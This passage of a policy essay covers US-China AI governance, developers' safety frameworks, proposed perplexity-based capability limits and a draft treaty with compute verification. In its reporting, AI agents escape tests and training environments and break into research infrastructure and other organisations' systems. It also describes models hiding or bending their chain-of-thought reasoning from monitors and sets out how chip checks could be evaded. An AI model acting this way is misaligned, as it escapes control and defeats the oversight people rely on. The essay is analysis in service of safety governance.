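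DeepSeek's own policy, published on 3 December, deals with danger more directly. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes three tiers, applied separately to cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek can publish a model less capable in these areas than the strongest existing open-weight model. A model that matches or exceeds it needs further analysis, protective measures and approval. If a model reaches the global frontier, DeepSeek will publish its weights only with documented evidence that it falls safely short of the company's red lines. Testers must evaluate each candidate model without the safeguards DeepSeek adds to its online service.

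This commitment is voluntary, and competition weakens it because the lower threshold rises whenever anyone publishes a stronger model. If Moonshot released a model that was better at cyberattacks, DeepSeek could publish a slightly weaker one without the extra review. Until it reached the red lines, each company would be following what competitors had released rather than a fixed safety standard. A law could set the same threshold for all of them.

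Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will push Beijing towards such a law, because surveillance and identity checks already make it hard to organise online. A cyber threat to Chinese interests is more likely to push Beijing towards one. American and British government testers rated the cyberattack abilities of recent Chinese models as significantly behind the frontier, which may explain why Chinese officials have tolerated their release. If so, officials might respond differently to an open model as capable as Mythos.

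### An organisation in Shanghai

In a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping urged countries to "encourage open source", but also called for AI to remain "always under human control" and for better measures against loss of control. Webster notes that "control" here means more than preventing an AI system from going rogue, and can include state control of the technology. In Webster's reading, the speech leaves the tension between openness and security unresolved.

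Xi also used the conference to present the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang had proposed a year earlier. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), WAICO will be an independent intergovernmental body that aims to promote cooperation and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Xinhua mentions no provision that would let WAICO limit AI models, send inspectors or penalise members.

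WAICO membership seems to be mainly about access to technology. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* describes WAICO as an offer to help developing countries close the "intelligence gap". Under China's draft export rules, the commerce ministry also promises members easier terms for technology they need for training, sharing and joint rule-making. In principle, China could enforce rules by withdrawing this access from members that broke them. But WAICO would first need such rules, and no other member could enforce them against China in the same way.

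The United States is not a member of WAICO and has its own network, Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI and minerals. Pax Silica had 24 signatories by late June, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Its declaration is not binding either. The Center for American Progress calls WAICO Beijing's answer to Pax Silica, but Li had proposed WAICO about five months before Pax Silica began. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and WAICO three weeks later, which suggests that some countries see the two groups as sources of technology rather than opposing sides.

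WAICO does not include the United States and Pax Silica does not include China, so neither group brings together the countries that would have to agree on a limit. Either could still spread common testing methods or reporting rules among its members, but if the two groups' methods differed, a later agreement between the United States and China would be harder to write.

### Two UN bodies

The United Nations brings both powers together. The General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which first reported in July 2026, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met that month. The panel has 40 members and a three-year term. It can assess evidence, but its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, chose not to make policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise its work.

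The dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July and was the first AI forum to include all 193 member states alongside companies, researchers and civil society. It has no power to adopt binding rules, and its current mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027. In consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to rank help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups chose safety. This helps explain why China emphasizes access, which many of the governments it wants to win over are asking for.

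The United States took part at working level and without much enthusiasm. It sent a White House science adviser, Katie Strickland, whose remarks emphasised adoption, economic growth and liberty. US opposition to global AI regulation still makes a binding UN agreement very unlikely for now.

The ten-month gap between the two sessions is a problem even though the forum only hosts discussions. The panel estimated that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. At that rate, that length would grow by a factor of about 2.7 to 5.7 between sessions. The panel can still be useful because it gives governments a common description of the risks that neither Washington nor Beijing wrote.

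### Safety, or slowing the leader?

China supports global AI rules, possibly because its leaders fear what uncontrolled AI could do to the country and to their hold on power. Or they may see rules as a way to slow the United States and gain influence while China catches up.

There is evidence that the concern is real. In 2025 the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, held its first dedicated session on AI since 2018. In May 2026 the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an established foreign policy think tank, warned that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. The think tank also believes only China and the United States have the resources to lead a response, according to AI Safety China's summary of its essay. Chinese officials are also very worried that Washington might use Mythos against them, but that worry fits both explanations,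 since it gives Beijing reason both to want American models restrained and to build its own.

China's proposals look more self-interested given how little they would restrict China itself. WAICO does not limit Chinese developers, and the October draft leaves their open releases mostly unrestricted. With a fifth of its rival's computing power, China would also lose less from many kinds of cap.

A 2025 essay in the Cairo Review argues that American attempts to hold back Chinese AI have blocked a global safety regime. Export controls do give Beijing a reason to distrust American safety proposals, but they do not prevent China from making its voluntary guidance on dangerous capabilities compulsory for Chinese companies.

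Binding safety rules for its own frontier companies would be one of the clearest signals China could send that it is serious about global ones. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* argues that American leaders will not take Chinese speeches about safety seriously while Chinese frontier companies have poor safety and transparency practices, but that binding rules at least as strong as California's SB 53 could change this. The suggestion is attractive because SB 53 places so little burden on developers. If China would not accept even that, its support for stricter global rules would be hard to believe. Accepting it would show some seriousness, but not much willingness to accept a competitive disadvantage.

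The kind of limit China supports would reveal more about its motives. Suppose, for illustration, that the best American model scores 100 on some measure of capability and the best Chinese model scores 90. A ceiling of 100 would stop American progress and let China catch up, so China would favor it even if it only wanted to slow the United States. A rule that let both sides improve by no more than 5 points a year would preserve the American lead, so Chinese support for it would be much better evidence of concern about safety. The second rule would also test American motives, because the United States should find it easier to accept if its objection is really that China would benefit.

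How Beijing restricts Chinese models will also be evidence of its motives. If officials ever stop a company from publishing a dangerous model but allow unrestricted use of it within China, they are probably protecting an asset. If they instead require safeguards on domestic use and limit how the developer uses the model internally, safety is the more likely reason.

Outsiders would find it difficult to trust any such domestic rule. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path* points out that treaty proposals often rely on independent national regulators, but that such independence is not even an aspiration in China's political system. This makes it easier for the party to restrain a Chinese company, since no court or agency is likely to stand in its way, but harder for others to confirm that it has done so. Foreign governments would need evidence that did not depend on a Chinese regulator's word.

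With that evidence, China's motives would matter less. Even in the prisoner's dilemma, a China that cared only about its position would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, and quick detection could deter it from cheating. Washington would not have enough reason to slow down without such evidence, even if China's concern about safety were sincere.

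## AI companies' pledges and their call for a coordinated slowdown

American and Chinese officials each doubt that the other's country would slow down, and AI companies have the same doubt about one another. For several years, the main limits on frontier developers were ones they wrote themselves. Most leading developers publish a safety framework, which names dangerous capabilities, explains how the company will test for them, and lists the safeguards it will put in place before training or releasing a model that has them. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. State laws now require large developers to publish such documents, but the companies still choose most of the contents and can revise them.

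### Pledges with a way out

In its first policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic made an unusually strong promise to pause the training of more powerful models if it could not get the required safeguards ready in time. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if a careful developer stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. The revised policy promises a delay only if Anthropic's leaders believe both that the company is ahead and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

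This is how a player in a prisoner's dilemma reasons, and it isn't foolish, since a pause by one company might have gained very little time. But the new policy no longer promises a pause when a rival is close behind, which is when such a promise matters most, because a company with a comfortable lead can pause without one.

Other companies' frameworks already made some commitments depend on what competitors do. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Google DeepMind has said that its adoption of its own protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

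These clauses resemble the reciprocity that sustains restraint in repeated games, but the penalty falls on people other than the offender. When a state answers a broken treaty by rearming, the cheater loses its advantage. A company that answers a careless rival by lowering its safeguards gains some speed and adds to a danger that everyone bears. Carelessness can also spread this way. If safeguards are rated from 0 to 10 and one developer releases a dangerous model at 3, a company at 8 could drop to 4 and still be more protective than that rival. A third company could then cite both to justify lowering its safeguards.

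### Asking to be bound

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems. On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to "support an international effort" to build the technical means and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The number of signatories later reached 1,171.

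The signatories want governments to have the option of slowing AI development in case AI systems that do AI research improve faster than people can understand or control them. As Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They say they went to a government because each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

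Many of the signatories run the research they want paced. They include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and the chief scientists of Meta and Thinking Machines, a smaller developer. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped to shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic had gone further on 4 June, when it became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause.

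In *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September, Pachocki (2026) argues at greater length that no developer has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed "for much longer". He is most worried about monitoring. OpenAI's main method is to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. This works best if training never rewards or penalises that reasoning, because the model then has no direct incentive to hide anything. Pachocki gives three reasons why the method is getting less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and the company has to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and newer ones can do more without writing any reasoning down.

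He hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common, but only as a stopgap. He wants frameworks like OpenAI's and Anthropic's to become "widely mandated safety bars", which outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. The same essay shows why he doesn't expect his own company to slow down alone. He writes that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier.

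*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that later that week Altman told staff he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival developers, though agreement could be difficult. Amodei published his own call for pacing that month.

Washington responded with another pledge. On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said at the White House that the companies had agreed to several layers of auditing and controls. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to turn the accord into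 binding regulation, according to *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026). Its later instruction to hire outside auditors by the end of December is a step toward such regulation, but audits do not limit what a company may build.

### Sincerity and self-interest

Critics suspect that the leading companies want to slow AI development now because they are ahead. *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* (Chen, 2026) argues that Amodei's call, which Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk endorsed, let the largest developers present themselves as the natural choice to write safety rules. Those developers can absorb compliance costs that would hurt smaller competitors. A bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general has urged Congress to legislate on AI safety without shielding the leading companies from competition.

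The design of a slowdown would determine whether it protects the leading companies. As with the United States and China, a fixed ceiling would let those behind catch up, while a limit on everyone's rate of improvement would preserve the current ranking. A ceiling that companies may cross once they have proved their safeguards would partly protect the leaders, because the richest companies can best afford the proof. Congress could reduce that advantage by applying the rule only to the few companies near the ceiling and having public evaluators do the testing.

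The companies' lobbying also gives reason to doubt how much they want what they ask for. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Alex Bores, a New York legislator, who accuses technology companies of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. His example is OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Anthropic's leaked draft bill, which was weaker than the company's public position, supports this complaint.

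The fear seems real, at least among researchers. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, writing that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. People don't usually give up jobs at such companies, or embarrass their employers, to protect a market position. But a company's lobbyists, who talk to legislators about particular clauses, can want different things from its researchers.

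Even a sincere developer could argue for speed. Pachocki thinks the best reason to keep training smarter models quickly is that people will need them for defence against other AI, for instance to secure infrastructure before attackers reach it. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, finds this circular, since it answers the danger of powerful AI with more powerful AI. The argument is sound for a company that cannot stop its rivals, because their models will exist whatever it does. It is much weaker if everyone slows down together, since the attackers' models would then improve more slowly too. That assumes attackers have no strong model from outside the agreement, so the objection about China applies here as well. Bessent said in September that if the Chinese pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters".

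Investors have their own reasons to oppose a slowdown. Axios reports that expectations about AI support roughly 40 per cent of the American stock market, and that a third of the country's wealth is in those same shares. A government that imposed a pause would be held responsible for the resulting losses.

### What OpenAI slowed

OpenAI has held back its own work several times since July, which gives some evidence of what a company will do when no rule requires it. On 20 July, it shut down a system it used for training after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. For two weeks, its newest models underwent no reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and the developer's software rewards good results. On 7 August, OpenAI moved GPT-6 Astra into more secure environments because early signs suggested the model might have "critical"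 cyber capabilities under the Preparedness Framework.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that the share of the company's processors working on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent in the week after that move. The amount used for other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of this compute, and that total use fell by only about 2 per cent. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the restrictions began.

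In September OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training environment. Later that month it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

OpenAI, a leading developer, stopped work and withheld a product while its rivals carried on, and it says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". This disproves the strongest pessimistic claim, that competition makes any unilateral restraint impossible. But the delays were short, and OpenAI's research as a whole did not slow down. By mid-August its AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day of human work, and the number of experiments per researcher was at a record high.

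The July pause also followed damage to the company's own systems. A developer whose infrastructure is under attack has good reason to stop regardless of what its rivals do, so the pause is weak evidence of how it would treat a risk that falls mostly on other people. Other motives can also be hard to separate from safety. In September OpenAI was so short of compute that it stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 plan, and a company in that position gives up less by pausing a training run. GPT-6.1 Astra is the better example because OpenAI gave up a product that was nearly ready, although a replacement arrived within about two months.

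A rule that restricts one named model frees chips that the company can use for its next one. A limit would therefore have to cover everything a company trains, or it would mostly change which model advances.

### A limit measured by perplexity

On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that developers agree on a general limit to how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limit could rise as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew, but a company would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. They suggested perplexity as a measure, which Pachocki had proposed eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

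Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Testers run the model on text it has not seen and record the probability it gave to each token that actually followed. For *n* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

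which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities. Suppose a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/8 and 1/32. Their product is 1/512, the cube root of that is 1/8, and the perplexity is 8. The model is about as uncertain as if it had to choose among eight equally likely tokens. An ordinary average of the three probabilities would be about 0.22 and hide how badly the model did on the third token. Better models have lower perplexity.

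Developers usually quote the natural logarithm of perplexity, called loss or log-perplexity. For a perplexity of 8, it is about 2.08. OpenAI tests its models on its own unpublished code, which is easier to predict than most text. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. At these scores, the typical probability a model assigns to the right token is 37, 40 and 47 per cent, respectively. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, where that probability would be about 50 per cent.

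The score has been falling quickly. METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models, fitted a trend to OpenAI's figures. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one, so companies that spent a year negotiating a first limit might pass it before they agreed on it.

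One advantage of basing a limit on perplexity is that engineers can measure it during training and stop the run before the model crosses the limit, whereas many dangerous abilities show up only in tests on a finished model. Perplexity also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a limit on compute does not. It suits Pachocki's concern about monitoring as well, because chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity. The score therefore reflects what the model can do without writing its reasoning down, which monitors cannot read. Under his proposal, companies would not cross the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone.

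### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomed the disclosure and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return, but listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit.

Loss describes a model before reinforcement learning and misses whatever that stage adds. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) gives Kaplan's figures, which compare loss with Anthropic's internal capabilities index, on which a higher score is better.

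| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

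The same is true of OpenAI's models over a longer period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 scored little better on perplexity than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. If companies had agreed in 2023 on a limit slightly below GPT-4's perplexity, it would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025, including the first reasoning models.

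Kaplan also thinks developers could game the measure, because changing the training data or test format can shift the score without changing what the model can do. His most serious objection is that if companies cap only the first stage of training, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, and "that may be a more dangerous path", as The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) quotes him. Pachocki's September essay gives this some support by describing how a model that seems to think in an aligned way can, after enough training on very hard tasks, learn to bend that thinking to reach its goal.

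These objections are stronger against using perplexity as the only measure than against using it at all. Kaplan would combine several measures, covering a model's overall capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. That would close the largest gap, but the more measures a limit has, the more room companies have to argue about whether they have reached it. Capping both loss and the compute used for reinforcement learning would be cruder but easier to check.

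### From a shared number to a binding rule

OpenAI's proposal is still a voluntary commitment. Constantin (2026) observes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

Before anyone could enforce a limit, the companies would need a common test. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own private code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of their loss curves but not the levels. The companies also divide text into tokens differently. If one model treats a word as a single token with probability 1/16, and another splits it into two tokens with probability 1/4 each, both predict the word equally well, since 1/4 × 1/4 is 1/16. Yet their per-token perplexities are 16 and 4. Testers could avoid this discrepancy by measuring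 uncertainty per character. They would also need a shared set of text that no developer had seen, which an outside body would have to keep secret and replace regularly.

Someone other than the developer would then have to run the test. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several independent organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor how much of the company's research is done by AI. This is the most useful of the recent offers because the evaluators could see a training run that never led to a product. But the company could withdraw their access unless a law guaranteed it.

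Competition law is an obstacle to a private agreement. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact to hold back better products closely resembles a cartel. In 1969 the Justice Department sued large American carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and they settled. Good motives might not be a sufficient defence. In 1978 an engineers' association argued that competitive bidding would endanger public safety, but the Supreme Court rejected the argument and held that it was for Congress to decide whether competition was harmful.

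Pachocki's version reduces the legal risk by having each company adopt the limits individually, since the law punishes agreements rather than independent decisions. But individual adoption also makes the limits weaker. In an assurance game, a company will hold back only if it is confident that its rivals will too, and a prosecutor would treat the assurances needed for that confidence as an agreement.

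Congress could remove this obstacle by exempting safety agreements from antitrust law. The Defense Production Act already gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they act under a voluntary agreement that the government has approved for national defence, though it is uncertain whether a slowdown would qualify. The simplest solution is a statute that sets the limit itself, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring with each other. American law also generally protects competitors that jointly petition the government for such a statute. The companies therefore have a practical reason, besides competition, to ask Washington for limits instead of negotiating their own.

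A statute could also set a penalty. Fines as small as those in the state laws would not deter a company that expected to win the race by crossing the limit, so regulators would need the power to stop a training run or keep the company from using the resulting model, even internally. The SAFE AI Act's proposed power to limit the growth of capabilities comes closest. The Act would cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, but not DeepSeek or Moonshot.

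## Draft treaties to halt superintelligence, and how compliance could be checked

A limit that bound DeepSeek and Moonshot as well as OpenAI and Anthropic would need an agreement between the United States and China. Neither government has proposed one, but several groups of researchers have. The most complete legal text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that was warning about superintelligence long before today's language models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out fifteen articles under which the two countries would lead a worldwide halt to the development of more capable general-purpose AI, possibly for decades.

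The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that ability, so the draft restricts the computing power, chips and research used to build such AI. It also presumes that anyone who trains a model above its limits without permission is trying to build a superintelligence.

### What the draft agreement requires

The United States and China would form an Executive Council that acts only when both agree. A technical body under it would track chips, review training runs and update the limits. In an emergency, the body's director could change a limit at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Other countries that joined would have access to AI chips that outsiders could not buy, but the council could amend the treaty without their consent. Taiwan, which makes most of the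 world's advanced AI chips, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for nuclear material.

The treaty would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that existed before the treaty. Any run above 10²² FLOP would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both on-site, and could use only techniques on an approved list. California's threshold is a hundred times higher than the ban's and the EU's is ten times higher, and crossing either only adds duties. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the treaty would have banned that run. People could keep using existing models. The limits count reinforcement learning as training, so Kaplan's main objection to a limit on perplexity does not apply to them.

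Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips would have to keep their chips in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many. Each country would have 120 days to find all such clusters and submit a register of their locations, quantities and serial numbers, which it would update every 90 days. Moving chips would require two weeks' notice and approval. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction.

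The draft also bans research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips, because better methods would let developers do more with less computing power. Governments would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited work. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

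Enforcement is weakest between the two founders, the United States and China. The Executive Council must agree by consensus to any challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site, and to any finding that a party has broken the treaty. Either founder could therefore veto an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the draft's model for these inspections, has a better rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the convention's council vote to stop it.

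The draft still lets a member with credible evidence of a serious breach act alone by imposing sanctions, sabotaging computers, seizing chips or, as a last resort, bombing a data centre. The other members promise not to treat this as aggression. A country may leave with a year's notice, but it must first give up its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, and it can still be attacked if it starts building again. It is hard to imagine either founder giving these up. If one of them broke the treaty, the more realistic penalty is that the other would start racing again, as in the repeated games.

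### From a limit to a number of chips

The length of a training run in seconds is its total FLOP divided by the combined operations per second of its chips. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the usual precision, but it is idle much of the time while it waits for data. At an effective rate of 4 × 10¹⁴, a thousand chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The table applies the same rate to other clusters, and its last column gives Scher and colleagues' rough judgement of how hard each would be to find.

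| H100s | Time to 10²² FLOP (needs approval) | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP (banned) | Finding the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | Probably easy |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 3 days | 9½ months | Becoming difficult |
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | Difficult |

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 chips would take two years to exceed the cap, rather than five, because they assume less precise arithmetic, which is twice as fast, and chips that are busy half the time. Either way, cheating with 16 chips would be slow. A cluster of about a thousand chips is more worrying because it could exceed the cap within a month. It would cost roughly $30 million and draw about 700 kilowatts, which would not stand out among ordinary factories.

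The largest sites are easy to see, but an operator that normally uses a 100,000-chip data centre to answer chatbot users could switch to training and pass the limit in seven hours. The building would look the same in satellite images before and after. Inspectors therefore need to know what the chips are running as well as where they are.

### How better algorithms wear away a cap

A fixed cap on training compute allows stronger models every year. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP would after one year produce a model that would originally have taken 3 × 10²⁴, and after three years one that would have taken 2.7 × 10²⁵. To hold capability constant, the technical body would have to cut the cap to about 3.7 × 10²² within three years. In a little over four years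 the cap would reach 10²², below which the draft requires no approval. Sixteen hidden chips could then train in 18 days a model that would originally have taken them five years.

The research ban is meant to prevent this. If it made each gain take twice as long, the same erosion would take more than eight years. But progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. If one more advance that large were published, the technical body would have to lower its limits at once.

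The draft's focus on training is also out of date, which is a more serious problem. Scher and colleagues chose that focus in 2025 because they thought existing models were not obviously capable of doing much to advance AI research. They warned that once a model could substantially automate that research, a treaty would also have to control how people used the model. OpenAI's agents now do more of the company's work than its staff do. If both governments signed the 2025 text now, such agents could keep running on declared chips. Searching for more efficient algorithms would be illegal, but inspectors would have to distinguish this from millions of permitted tasks.

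### Locating the chips

Governments already have most of the tools for finding large clusters of AI chips. Nvidia designs most of these chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of TSMC's most advanced machines, so a few companies' sales records cover much of the world's stock. Satellites can detect the power lines, substations and waste heat of a site with 10,000 chips or more. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's scientific advisers, lists the amount and location of compute among the things inspectors could verify now or soon.

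Under MIRI's timetable, inspectors would reach every cluster above 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day, and those above 100 by the hundredth. Finding the remaining clusters would take up to two years, which conflicts with the 120-day deadline in the treaty's text. A country could miss that deadline in good faith, and its rival could not easily tell this from cheating.

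Sales records don't cover smuggled chips. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would be enough for a hundred secret clusters of a thousand chips each. The Chinese government would also have to provide the records of Chinese chipmakers, which supply a growing share of their home market.

Chips that report their own location could help check compliance, but the security they would need does not yet exist. An owner could refuse to install the necessary software, and a determined state could probably fake the signal. Scher and colleagues expect such reporting to work mainly against companies and criminals.

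A register of chips would show each government how much computing power the other has and where to attack it. The register would include clusters belonging to intelligence agencies and armed forces, so the transparency trade-off that limited earlier treaties applies here too. The draft allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, which would make the treaty easier to accept but would also make military bases the obvious place to hide a banned project.

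### Checking what the chips run

The cheapest method is to connect chips with slow cables. Training a large model requires chips to exchange far more data than answering users' questions does, so inspectors could install cables that are fast enough for answering questions but too slow for training. The equipment is ordinary and reveals almost nothing about the model. But the method depends on how developers trained models in 2025, and a training technique that needed less communication between chips would defeat it. This is one reason the draft bans research into such techniques.

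A more ambitious method is to rerun some of the chips' computations. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a design published by MIRI, begins with network taps, devices that copy the data going into and out of a group of chips. The system stores a fingerprint of each record so that the operator cannot alter the record later undetected. Inspectors then choose records at random and rerun the computations on machines with no outside connection. If the results don't match, the chips were doing something other than what the operator declared.

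Checking a random sample of records keeps verification affordable. If 1 per cent of an operator's records were false, 300 random checks would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. If only 0.1 per cent were false, the same chance would require about 3,000 checks. Sampling cannot detect work that left no record, so the taps must cover every connection.

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on the same kind of design, argues that a rival could learn little about covert AI development from simpler figures like total training FLOP or the share of compute that goes to training. An operator could report the right total and still have trained a forbidden model.

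Engineers have started to build parts of this system. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware company Amodo, describes a pilot that repeats computations on one rack of Nvidia chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the results, including failures. Both companies have an interest in sounding optimistic, and one rack is far smaller than a data centre with 100,000 chips. Supporters of this approach think a usable system is one or two years away. Chips with built-in controls strong enough to resist attack by a state might take two to five years.

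Repeating a computation requires the model's weights and the user's input, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. The proposed design keeps both in a sealed room and reveals only whether the results matched, much like the INF Treaty's missile sensor. A fault in the seal could leak a frontier model to a rival, so each government would probably insist on building or taking apart the equipment itself.

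Compliance would be even harder to check for AI in weapons. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) concludes that detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons face severe political obstacles. The understanding on military AI that Bessent described after Shenzhen falls into this category. A limit on large training runs would burden the two economies more but would be easier to check.

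### Inspectors, spies and whistleblowers

Under the draft, inspectors could enter a suspected site within 24 hours of the council's decision, up to twenty times a year in each country. Officials would watch the site in the meantime and search vehicles leaving it. Inspectors would recognise a data centre immediately from its racks and cooling equipment, but they would have more trouble establishing what it had run the month before, because an operator can delete files much faster than it can move a thousand chips.

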